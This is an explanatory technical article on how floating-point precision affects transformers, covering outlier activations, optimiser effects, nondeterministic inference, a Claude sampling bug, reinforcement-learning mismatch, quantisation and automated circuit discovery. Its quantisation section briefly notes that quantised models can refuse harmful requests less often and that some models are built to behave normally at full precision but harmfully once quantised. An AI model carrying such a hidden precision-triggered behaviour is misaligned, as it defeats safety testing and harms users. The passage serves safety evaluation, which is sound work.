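They also wanted a measure that didn't depend on a threshold, and chose kurtosis. For the values $x_1,\dots,x_d$ in one token's vector, with mean $\mu$,

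$$K=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j(x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j(x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so it is very sensitive to a few extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose every feature points in a random direction, chosen in the standard way by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and then rescaling the vector. The coordinates of the features' sum then also follow a normal distribution, so a stream without special coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3.

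For example, suppose 1,279 coordinates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining one has a value of 20. Ignoring the tiny change in the mean, the kurtosis is

$$K\approx\frac{(1{,}279\times3+20^4)/1{,}280}{\big((1{,}279+20^2)/1{,}280\big)^2}=\frac{128.0}{1.312^2}\approx74.$$

That one coordinate contributes almost 98% of the sum of fourth powers. A random rotation would spread its value over all the coordinates, at about 0.56 each, and bring the kurtosis back to about 3.

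The trained model behaved the same way. Its kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same vectors. A high value is good evidence that some coordinates are special, but a value of 3 doesn't prove that none are, because the features could happen to be normally distributed.

### Rotating the model

Before testing precision, Elhage and colleagues tested normalisation, the one step in a standard transformer's forward pass that clearly depends on the choice of coordinates. LayerNorm subtracts the average over all coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. They replaced it with a version that subtracts nothing and learns one scale for the whole vector, so rotation doesn't affect it. The model performed just as well and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme, so LayerNorm's dependence on coordinates didn't cause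 them.

The new normalisation also made the model's function exactly rotation-invariant in real-number arithmetic, so rotating the model could affect its outputs only through rounding. The researchers rotated all the trained model's matrices that read from or write to the stream, as in the equations above, which removed the outliers from individual coordinates. If the model needed them there to preserve small features, its predictions should have become worse. On average, the loss rose slightly from its original value of about 3.02, but by much less than it varies between random seeds.

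This rules out a meaningful benefit in the forward pass of the finished model, but rounding could still have shaped the gradients during training. The researchers therefore trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, so all the layers worked in one set of coordinates while the stream stored its values in another. The other used a different rotation for every read and write, so no two layers shared coordinates. Neither change limits the functions a model can learn, and after about a billion tokens both models had essentially the same loss as the ordinary model.

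| Model | Kurtosis in the stored stream | Kurtosis in the layers' coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | Same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The equal losses are moderate evidence against the precision hypothesis, since mixing large and small features in every stored coordinate did no visible harm. The shared-rotation model is stronger evidence against it, because the outliers formed in the layers' coordinates rather than in those of the stored stream, where blocks add their outputs together and absorption would erase small features. The independent-rotation model suggests that layers produce large outliers only when many of them work in the same coordinates and reinforce one another.

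Elhage and colleagues call the case against rounding strong but "not completely airtight". Matrix products and gradients also involve rounding, and in the shared-rotation model those calculations still use the layers' coordinates. None of the tests changed the number format, either. After ruling out the other candidates, the researchers suspected Adam, but they had not tested it and accepted that the cause might be a mechanism nobody had yet identified.

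### Testing Adam directly

Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its steps depend on the coordinates in which a program stores the weights. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1. Adam moves both by about the learning rate $\eta$. In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient has components of about 7.1 and 7.0, and Adam again moves by $\eta$ along each. In the original coordinates, this step moves the first weight by about $1.4\eta$ and the second by almost nothing. Ordinary gradient descent would take the same step in either set of coordinates.

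Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared optimisers on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. Their OrthoAdam optimiser rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's calculation, and rotates the resulting step back. RMSProp keeps Adam's division by recent gradient size but doesn't average the gradients themselves. All the models in this table add 1 to the denominator of the attention softmax and use normalisation with a single learned scale:

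| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

The two gradient-descent models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. *S2D* (2026) cites a similar comparison that also found much lower kurtosis with gradient descent than with Adam.

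OrthoAdam provides the most useful evidence about rounding because it leaves the weights and activations in their usual coordinates and changes only the coordinates in which Adam calculates its averages. If rounding in the usual coordinates were enough to create outliers, they should have remained, but they didn't.

Adam isn't the only cause. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis was still 381 when the normalisation had a separate scale for each coordinate, and 188 with LayerNorm. Either Adam or these per-coordinate operations can apparently produce outliers without the other, which explains why Elhage and colleagues saw no improvement from changing the normalisation alone.

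A model trained with OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax also had a kurtosis of 323. In a longer run, most of the remaining outliers were at the first position, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 at the other positions. These are probably the massive activations that accompany an attention sink. It is unclear why they still line up with individual coordinates, since ordinary softmax doesn't favour any coordinate of the residual stream. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with both OrthoAdam and the modified softmax had a kurtosis of about 3 at every position. Its perplexity was slightly better than a standard model's, so it didn't need outliers to perform well.

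### Normalisation and similar inputs

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) measure kurtosis differently. They first average each coordinate's size over many inputs, so the result is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and $d$ when one dominates completely. The example with a single value of 20 would score about 73 on this scale.

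One experiment compared 125-million-parameter models trained in mixed FP16 and FP32 precision with either AdamW or SOAP, an optimiser that applies AdamW in rotated coordinates and updates the rotation during training. With the same learning rate and $\varepsilon$, switching to SOAP reduced average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Both runs used the same number formats, so the formats can't explain the difference.

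Lowering the learning rate also reduced outliers, as did increasing $\varepsilon$, which makes Adam adapt less to each weight. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found that higher learning rates raised the ratio of the largest to the median activation with every optimiser it tested. Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole, consistently had the lowest ratio.

He and colleagues saw outliers with every kind of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned parameters. Outliers shrank greatly when they removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on 6 billion tokens, kurtosis rose above 600 in the standard model but stayed below 10 in the model without normalisation layers, at about the same loss. Both models used AdamW, so Adam doesn't produce extreme outliers in every architecture. He and colleagues attribute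 the extreme outliers of large language models to an interaction between normalisation layers and optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight separately.

They also give a partial explanation that doesn't involve rounding. Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. If $\mathcal K$ is their version of kurtosis, then

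$$n^2d\,\mathcal K+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. For vectors of equal length, it equals $nd^2$ if they are all perpendicular and $n^2d^2$ if they are identical. So when a layer receives very similar vectors, at least one term on the left must be large. Either a few coordinates dominate, which raises $\mathcal K$, or many coordinates vary together, which raises the second term.

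If every vector is the same, for instance, that vector could have all its length in one coordinate, giving a kurtosis of $\mathcal K=d$, or spread it evenly across all coordinates, giving $\mathcal K=1$. The two cases differ only by a rotation, so the equation alone doesn't predict outlier coordinates. The optimiser seems to matter, since He and colleagues found that the link between similar vectors and high kurtosis depended on whether the optimiser adapts each coordinate separately. In a standard 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the layer where the average correlation between token vectors exceeded 0.8.

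### Larger models

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas at a larger scale, combining Muon with single-scale normalisation and an extra learned projection for the embeddings. The resulting model had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. Quantisation converts a trained model's numbers to a smaller format to save memory, and outliers make it harder because one large value forces coarser spacing on the values quantised with it. After 4-bit quantisation, the model averaged 35.7 across ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for one trained with Adam.

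*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reports that the model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. It also cautions that the optimiser's effect must be separated from that of the architecture changes. The result shows that a long training run doesn't always produce outliers, but it is weaker evidence about which change prevented them.

In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) confirm that rotation can remove existing outliers from the residual stream of large trained language models without changing their output. They rotated models including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, then quantised the weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by at most 0.47, and the 70-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its performance on other tasks.

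### FP16 against BF16

One study that did vary the training format seems to point the other way. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained 6-billion-parameter models for 75,000 steps in either FP16 or BF16 mixed precision, with two levels of weight decay. They then quantised the weights and activations to 8-bit integers. The scores below are averages over eight language tasks:

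| Weight decay | Training format | Score before quantisation | Score after | Outlier coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | BF16 | 65.93 | 66.11 | 2 |
| 0.1 | FP16 | 64.89 | 64.40 | 2 |
| 0.01 | BF16 | 65.42 | 65.90 | 0 |
| 0.01 | FP16 | 64.91 | 63.87 | 8 |

Quantisation harmed both FP16 models but neither BF16 model. In one closely examined layer, the FP16 model's activations had 6.9 times the quantisation error of the BF16 model's, and its attention weights had four times the spectral norm. The choice of format therefore appears to have affected the learned weights.

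The evidence on outlier coordinates is weaker. The count differed between formats only at the lower weight decay, and it depended on how outliers were defined. Under the rule in the table, a value counts as large if it is more than four standard deviations above the average for its token. With Dettmers' original threshold of 6, none of the models had any outliers. Ahmadian and colleagues found no clear relationship between these counts and the damage from quantisation. Their fully trained 410-million-parameter model had 55 outlier coordinates under the rule in the table, but quantisation lowered its score by only half a point.

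Ahmadian and colleagues' results are largely consistent with the rotation experiments. They asked whether the number format changes how well a model performs after quantisation, while Elhage and colleagues asked why large values line up with particular coordinates. Adam could cause the alignment, and the format could affect how large the values become.

The FP16 models had more trouble than the BF16 models, which also counts against the original hypothesis. If models separated features to avoid absorption, outliers should be worse in BF16, because its spacing is coarser. Ahmadian and colleagues suggest that FP16's narrower range made underflow more likely, but they didn't test this. The FP16 runs also needed FP32 arithmetic in their normalisation layers to converge, which may be another difference between the two groups. The study appears to have trained only one model per setting.

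A clearer test would train matched models with Adam and OrthoAdam, each in FP32, BF16 and FP16. If the format affected outliers only with Adam, rounding would probably be amplifying outliers that the optimiser had started. If the OrthoAdam models had high kurtosis in the 16-bit formats but not in FP32, it would be plausible again that rounding can create outliers.

### Training with 4-bit numbers

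Much coarser formats should make any rounding effect easier to see. NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of 16 neighbouring numbers. If the largest magnitude in a block is 20, the scale is about 3.3, and every magnitude below 0.83 rounds to zero. If the other values in the block follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, more than half of them round to zero.

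In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models in BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 with the same AdamW settings. Their NVFP4 method rounds the inputs to most matrix products but keeps sensitive parts, including the last four layers, in higher precision. Large activations moved between coordinates early in training, then settled into a small, fixed set of coordinates, which the researchers call hot channels.

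The largest activations were smaller with plain NVFP4 than with BF16. Dong and colleagues think this is because the 4-bit format clips large values and rounds small ones to zero. When they corrected part of the rounding error in the hot channels, the activations became closer to those in the BF16 model. However, in the gate projections of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, NVFP4 training made a measure of overall size grow explosively. Low precision can therefore make a model's values larger or smaller, and coarser rounding didn't always produce larger outliers.

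*TetraJet-v2* (2025) also reports that a small set of activation channels stays large across inputs and steps during NVFP4 training. It selects these channels about 1% of the way through training and keeps the same set from then on, whereas Dong and colleagues saw large values still changing position thousands of steps into training.

These experiments test the rotation argument only indirectly. Many hot channels are inside gates, which process each coordinate separately, so those coordinates are special even in exact arithmetic. The 4-bit rounding also affects the inputs to matrix products, not the additions in the residual stream that motivated the original hypothesis. Dong and colleagues say their conclusions are based largely on correlations and call for stronger causal evidence.

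### Testing a plausible explanation

The precision hypothesis was plausible but did poorly when tested. Observing a trained model more closely wouldn't have shown this. Rotation provided a test because it changes which numbers a program rounds without changing the model's function in exact arithmetic.

Qiu and Yao ran the same kind of test on GPT-2 with a modified softmax and got the opposite result. Changing only the rounding stopped the failure. In both cases, the intervention was much more informative than the presence of rounding error or the plausibility of the explanation.

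Outlier coordinates are real properties of the trained weights, and the evidence gives little reason to treat them as learned artefacts of the number format. However, a large value alone doesn't show that a coordinate represents a meaningful feature. Rotating the residual stream and its weights changes which coordinates look important but preserves each head's attention pattern and its effect on the output. The rotation therefore preserves a circuit description based on heads and directions, but may invalidate one based on individual coordinates.

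## The same weights run with different arithmetic

A model's answers can change when a company moves it to another kind of chip or serves it to more users at once, even though its weights, and the circuits it learned, stay the same. During reinforcement learning, however, a model trains on its own answers, so rounding that changes those answers can also change the weights.

### How other users' requests affect the sum

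Servers process requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the program adds numbers, so the other requests can affect a given answer, which they would not do in exact arithmetic.

A GPU has many processing cores. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so many kernels split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results. Floating-point addition is not associative, so this regrouping can change the result.

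*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) attributes the changing order of summation to the way a GPU schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines quote this explanation but argue that the main cause is batch size, which varies with the number of requests on the server. They repeated one BF16 matrix product 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. A language model's forward pass also normally contains no sums whose order depends on which core finishes first. The server would give the same answers to the same batch, but users can't control which other requests are in it.

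### From a near-tie to a different answer

These differences matter most when two tokens have almost the same logit. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, a program always chooses the token with the highest logit. Suppose the two leading tokens are "know" and "have", with logits near 20. The nearest BF16 numbers are 20 and 20.125, and the midpoint between them is 20.0625:

| Order of addition | "know" before rounding | "know" in BF16 | "have" before rounding | "have" in BF16 | Choice |
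|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.065 | 20.125 | 20.060 | 20 | "know" |
| Second | 20.061 | 20 | 20.064 | 20.125 | "have" |

Each logit moved by only 0.004, but the chosen token changed. Rounding also turned a near-tie into a gap of 0.125, which makes the chosen token appear 13% more likely than the other.

Yuan and colleagues found a case in which two runs ranked the words "know" and "have" differently. The first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of about 0.125, which is the spacing between adjacent BF16 values from 16 to 32.

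Each chosen token becomes part of the model's input for the next one. After a flip, the two runs have different inputs, so their answers can diverge even without further rounding differences. Longer answers are more likely to contain a flip. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, two 500-token answers would match completely about 61% of the time, while two 10,000-token answers would almost never match.

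Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. A transformer needs such kernels for normalisation, matrix products and attention, which all involve sums. For matrix products, Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for every batch size, and this ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

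Attention is harder because a server may process a text in several pieces and store the keys and values from earlier ones. If it divides 1,000 stored keys among four cores, each core gets 250. A different number of cores would split the keys at different points. Thinking Machines instead fixed the size of each group of keys, so 1,000 keys always form three groups of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, even with an improved attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on this work.

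Batch invariance makes answers repeatable but not more accurate. It also hides variation that an ordinary server would reveal. If a deterministic server always returned "Queens", repeating the question 1,000 times would never produce the alternative.

### Precision and reasoning scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect test results. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming questions, using greedy decoding. Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems:

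| Model | Spread in accuracy, BF16 / FP16 / FP32 (percentage points) | Spread in answer length, BF16 / FP16 / FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 / 5.7 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 / 6.0 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 / 1.3 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The spreads are standard deviations across the 12 configurations. For answer length, the spread is the average of the standard deviations for each question. The DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning and had a limit of 32,768 tokens. The other two models had a limit of 2,048, which restricted how much their answer lengths could vary.

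The largest spread in accuracy, 9.2 points, amounts to less than three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On 500 easier mathematics problems, the same model's spread was only 1.0 points in BF16, 1.1 in FP16 and 0.1 in FP32. The wording of its answers diverged between configurations on 99.6% of those problems in BF16, 86.0% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32 (the paper's main text gives 2.2% for FP32). Most of these changes in wording evidently had little effect on the average score.

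Before the answers diverged, the probability of the top token varied about seven times as much in BF16 as in FP16. The gaps between adjacent representable values are eight times as wide in BF16, so the similar ratio supports rounding as the cause.

Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling, in which a program picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. With 64 answers to each AIME problem, the Qwen-based DeepSeek model's average accuracy varied by 0.37 points across configurations in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. Random choices alone could produce differences of this size, so these results don't isolate the effect of rounding. They do suggest that averaging many answers greatly reduces the variation across configurations.

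Full FP32 inference roughly doubles the time and memory a model needs. Yuan and colleagues' alternative, LayerCast, stores weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Other tests have found larger effects. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, cites work in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero.

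### Mismatched precision in Claude

Precision faults in deployed systems can have larger effects than flipping a close choice. In September 2025, Anthropic published a technical report on three bugs that intermittently degraded its Claude models' responses. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another came from a server misconfiguration, and the third emerged when engineers tried to fix a problem with mixed precision.

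In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero when it ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model calculated next-token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler set some operations to run in FP32 because the chip's vector processor works in that format. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore disagree and drop it from the list of candidates.

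As a simplified example, suppose the highest token probability is 0.4010 in FP32, which BF16 rounds to 0.4004. If a program finds the maximum in FP32 and then keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high, it discards the most probable token.

The engineers first used a workaround, then rewrote the sampling code on August 26, 2025. The rewrite exposed a compiler bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens but doesn't guarantee an exact result. According to the technology news site InfoQ (2025), the bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to a summary titled *a postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the fault there, and then switched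 to exact top-k with higher precision.

The weights were intact throughout, so analyzing Claude's circuits on other hardware would not have revealed the fault. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms. Tests on one platform could easily have missed a failure on another.

### When the sampling and training programs disagree

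Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves two programs. A fast sampling program, such as vLLM, generates answers, and a grader rewards the good ones. A separate training program then recalculates the probability of each token and adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. Both programs use the same weights, but their kernels and rounding differ.

Let $\pi$ denote the probabilities in the training program and $\mu$ those in the sampling program. In its simplest form, training follows

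$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The correct gradient for the training program would average over answers drawn from $\pi$.

Suppose two tokens both lead to a reward of 1. The training program gives each a probability of 0.5, but the sampling program gives them 0.53 and 0.47. The gradient for the first token's logit is then $0.53\times0.5-0.47\times0.5=0.03$, so training makes the first token more likely even though it is no better than the second. If the two programs' probabilities matched, the gradient would be zero. Common methods subtract the average reward for the prompt, which removes this error when every answer scores the same. The error remains at points in the text where the answers that follow tend to score above or below that average.

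The mismatch can be large for individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling et al., 2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model in BF16. After "The problem states", the most likely next token in the sampling program was "that". In the training program, it was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 56%.

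A standard remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each answer's contribution by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. This corrects the average but can produce extreme multipliers for long answers. If the training program gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the sampling program does, a 5,000-token answer gets a multiplier of about 148. Practical methods limit or discard these multipliers, which brings back some of the bias.

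Experiments show that the mismatch itself can make training fail. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics without correcting for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when they corrected for it with importance sampling, or when the two programs produced identical bits.

Zhong and colleagues built a sampling program that matches the training program exactly and compared it with vLLM. They used a simple learning rule with one update per batch of answers. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter model's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, while with the matching program it reached 0.753. In a test with a smaller model, an update moved 17.3% of token probabilities in the wrong direction when vLLM supplied the answers, and none when the matching program did.

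### FP16 against BF16

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch between the training and inference programs. The range of a model's values is already established when reinforcement learning begins, so they consider FP16's finer spacing more useful than BF16's wider range. Measured over whole answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

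One test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A reliable training method should eventually teach the model to solve nearly all of them. With BF16 and no correction for the mismatch, accuracy peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The only correction that kept BF16 training stable reached 95% on these problems and 34% on AIME 2024, while FP16 reached 99% and 39%.

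In a further test, training stayed in BF16 and only the sampling precision increased. Training became stable when sampling ran in FP32, but sampling took nearly three times as long. Reducing the mismatch between training and sampling therefore helped, even with the training arithmetic unchanged.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a much smaller mismatch with FP16. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the answers became more varied during training instead of less. However, the researchers had also corrected a mixed-precision setting, so the number format may not be the only cause.

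### Is precision the cause?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Beyond Precision*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and saw the mismatch grow as accuracy collapsed around step 300. An FP16 run collapsed similarly. Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small, although both programs still used low-precision arithmetic.

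One proposed schedule keeps the higher learning rate at first and then halves it at regular intervals. The timing depends on when the average answer suddenly becomes longer, which happened around step 100, well before the collapse. Under some assumptions, the error in the gradient is provably at most proportional to the square of the answer's length. The schedule stabilised training in both BF16 and FP16.

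These results show that the mismatch depends on how training changes the weights as well as on the number format. They don't show that rounding is harmless, because smaller updates can limit the damage from a bad gradient without removing the error. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training moves the weights into regions where rounding has a larger effect, but they have not tested this directly.

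Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, offer a more specific explanation. They ran the sampling and training programs either compiled, which fuses operations together, or in eager mode, which runs them separately. All four combinations used BF16:

| Sampling program | Training program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Compiled | Stable |
| Eager | Eager | Stable |
| Compiled | Eager | Collapse |
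| Eager | Compiled | Collapse |

Fused operations can keep intermediate results in FP32 and round only the final result to BF16, whereas separate operations round after each step. Suppose one operation produces 1.003 and the next multiplies it by 100. Separate operations round 1.003 to 1, so the result is 100. If the operations are fused and 1.003 stays in FP32, the product is 100.3, which rounds to 100.5 in BF16.

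Ke and colleagues then changed where the training program rounds in one calculation, the rotation of queries and keys that encodes each token's position. This prevented collapse in all four models tested, but it reduced the average mismatch by only 22%, 3% and 9% in the three models they examined more closely. Where the mismatch occurs seems to matter more than its average size. Raising precision in another part of the calculation, but only in the training program, slightly increased the mismatch in two models because the sampling program still handled the rest of the calculation differently.

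Together, these experiments indicate that BF16 contributes to training collapse but is not its root cause. BF16 training was stable when the two programs rounded in the same places, and Zhang and colleagues' run failed even in FP16. There is stronger evidence that mismatched arithmetic can cause collapse, because training succeeded when Zhong and colleagues removed the mismatch. Most of these experiments used Qwen-family models and mathematics problems, so it is unclear how common the failure is with other models and tasks.

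A mismatch can also arise when the training program copies its weights to the sampling program. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a typical Adam update is about 1% of that gap, so most updates would disappear if the program rounded the new weight to BF16. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) treats such losses as a hidden mismatch between training and inference. If the training program keeps FP32 copies, small updates can accumulate there, but a weight in the sampling program changes only once its rounded BF16 value does.

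Reinforcement learning can thus turn a difference in how a model is run into a difference in its weights. The studies above measured rewards, probabilities and gradients, but not circuits. Models that collapse must have learned something different, but it is unknown whether mismatches also change the circuits in runs that succeed.

### Quantised models

Quantisation is a larger change than adding numbers in another order. If the original weight is 0.37 and the smaller format can store only multiples of 0.1, the program uses 0.4 every time. Even exact arithmetic would then give a different output, so quantisation changes the function the model computes. The error in the weight is the same for every user and every batch, so repeating a question won't average it out.

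Quantisation can affect safety because whether a chat model refuses a request can depend on the first few words of its response. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to beginning with a refusal and 40% to beginning with help, a logit gap of 0.41. If quantisation shifts that gap by 0.5 in favour of helping, the probability of refusal drops to 48%, and greedy decoding now produces the helpful opening. The same shift would hardly affect an answer that had a 99% probability. A quantised model could therefore keep its average score on a general benchmark while responding differently to borderline harmful requests.

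Quantisation can make models refuse more or less often, depending on the model, the number of bits and the method. Researchers have also found that knowledge a model was trained to forget can return after quantisation, and that some models can behave normally at full precision but harmfully once quantised.

Quantisation during reinforcement learning adds another source of mismatch. *FP8-RL* (2026) generates answers in FP8 for speed and uses importance sampling to correct for the resulting differences. The correction is meant to keep training stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished model behaves the same way in FP8 and BF16.

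### What a test at one precision can predict

The choice between BF16, FP16 and FP32 often makes little difference to average scores. Qi and colleagues ran the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in all three formats, without further training, and higher precision did not consistently improve its scores. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32 on AIME 2024, and 62.4%, 63.1% and 62.4% on another mathematics test.

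A test at one 16-bit precision is therefore reasonable evidence about average performance at another, if the test covers many questions and the deployed program works correctly. It is much weaker evidence about any particular answer. A single greedy run on 30 difficult problems can also give a misleading score, as Yuan and colleagues' results show.

Rare behaviour is harder to predict. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 independent tests won't produce one, even if testing and deployment use identical arithmetic. Small shifts in probability between programs can also make harmful answers more or less common without noticeably changing the model's average behaviour.

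Developers should repeat safety tests on the quantised version of a model, using the same serving program and hardware as in deployment. They should also compare the original and quantised models' responses to each prompt. If each model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, their scores match, but the quantised model could comply with five requests that the original refused.

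## Circuit analyses at lower precision and through different code

An analyst can miss a circuit in an intact model by running the model in low-precision arithmetic. The clearest evidence comes from automated circuit discovery, which makes thousands of decisions based on small differences between outputs.

### How ACDC finds a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC represents a model as a graph and automates the search for the edges that matter to a given task. The nodes are components such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small has about 33,000 edges at this level of detail.

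One of their tasks is indirect object identification. In one prompt, John and Mary go to a store, and the text breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The model should predict "John". A corrupted prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie has the same structure but no repeated name to indicate the answer. ACDC works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every component's output.
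2. Start at the model's final output and pick one edge that leads into it.
3. Replace the value on that edge with the saved corrupted value.
4. Measure how much further the model's predictions have moved from the original ones.
5. Cut the edge permanently if the change is below a threshold $\tau$, or restore it otherwise.
6. Repeat for every edge, working back towards the input.

If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph that remains so far and $H'$ the same graph without the edge being tested, ACDC cuts the edge when

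$$D(G\,\|\,H')-D(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the full model gives "John" a probability of 0.8 and "Mary" 0.2, and patching the first edge changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. $D$ then rises from 0 to 0.026. ACDC cuts the edge if the threshold is 0.0575 but keeps it if the threshold is 0.00398.

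Conmy and colleagues used both thresholds. The higher one left nine attention heads, all in a 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The lower one left 443 edges, which involved types of head missed at the higher threshold but also heads outside the hand-found circuit.

Faster methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients but can be less accurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters. Circuits from ACDC kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while those from one gradient method kept 2% to 15%.

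### How rounding can hide or exaggerate an edge

Suppose a program stores the residual stream in FP8 (E4M3), where neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 1 apart. If a coordinate is 10 and a head adds 0.4 on the original prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one, both sums round to 10. Patching the head then has no effect on that coordinate, and if the same happens in every other coordinate, ACDC removes the edge.

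Rounding can also make an edge look more important than it is. If the head adds 0.55 on the original prompt and 0.45 on the corrupted one, the sums round to 11 and 10, so a difference of 0.1 becomes 1. Either mistake can affect later decisions, because ACDC tests each edge in the graph left by earlier cuts.

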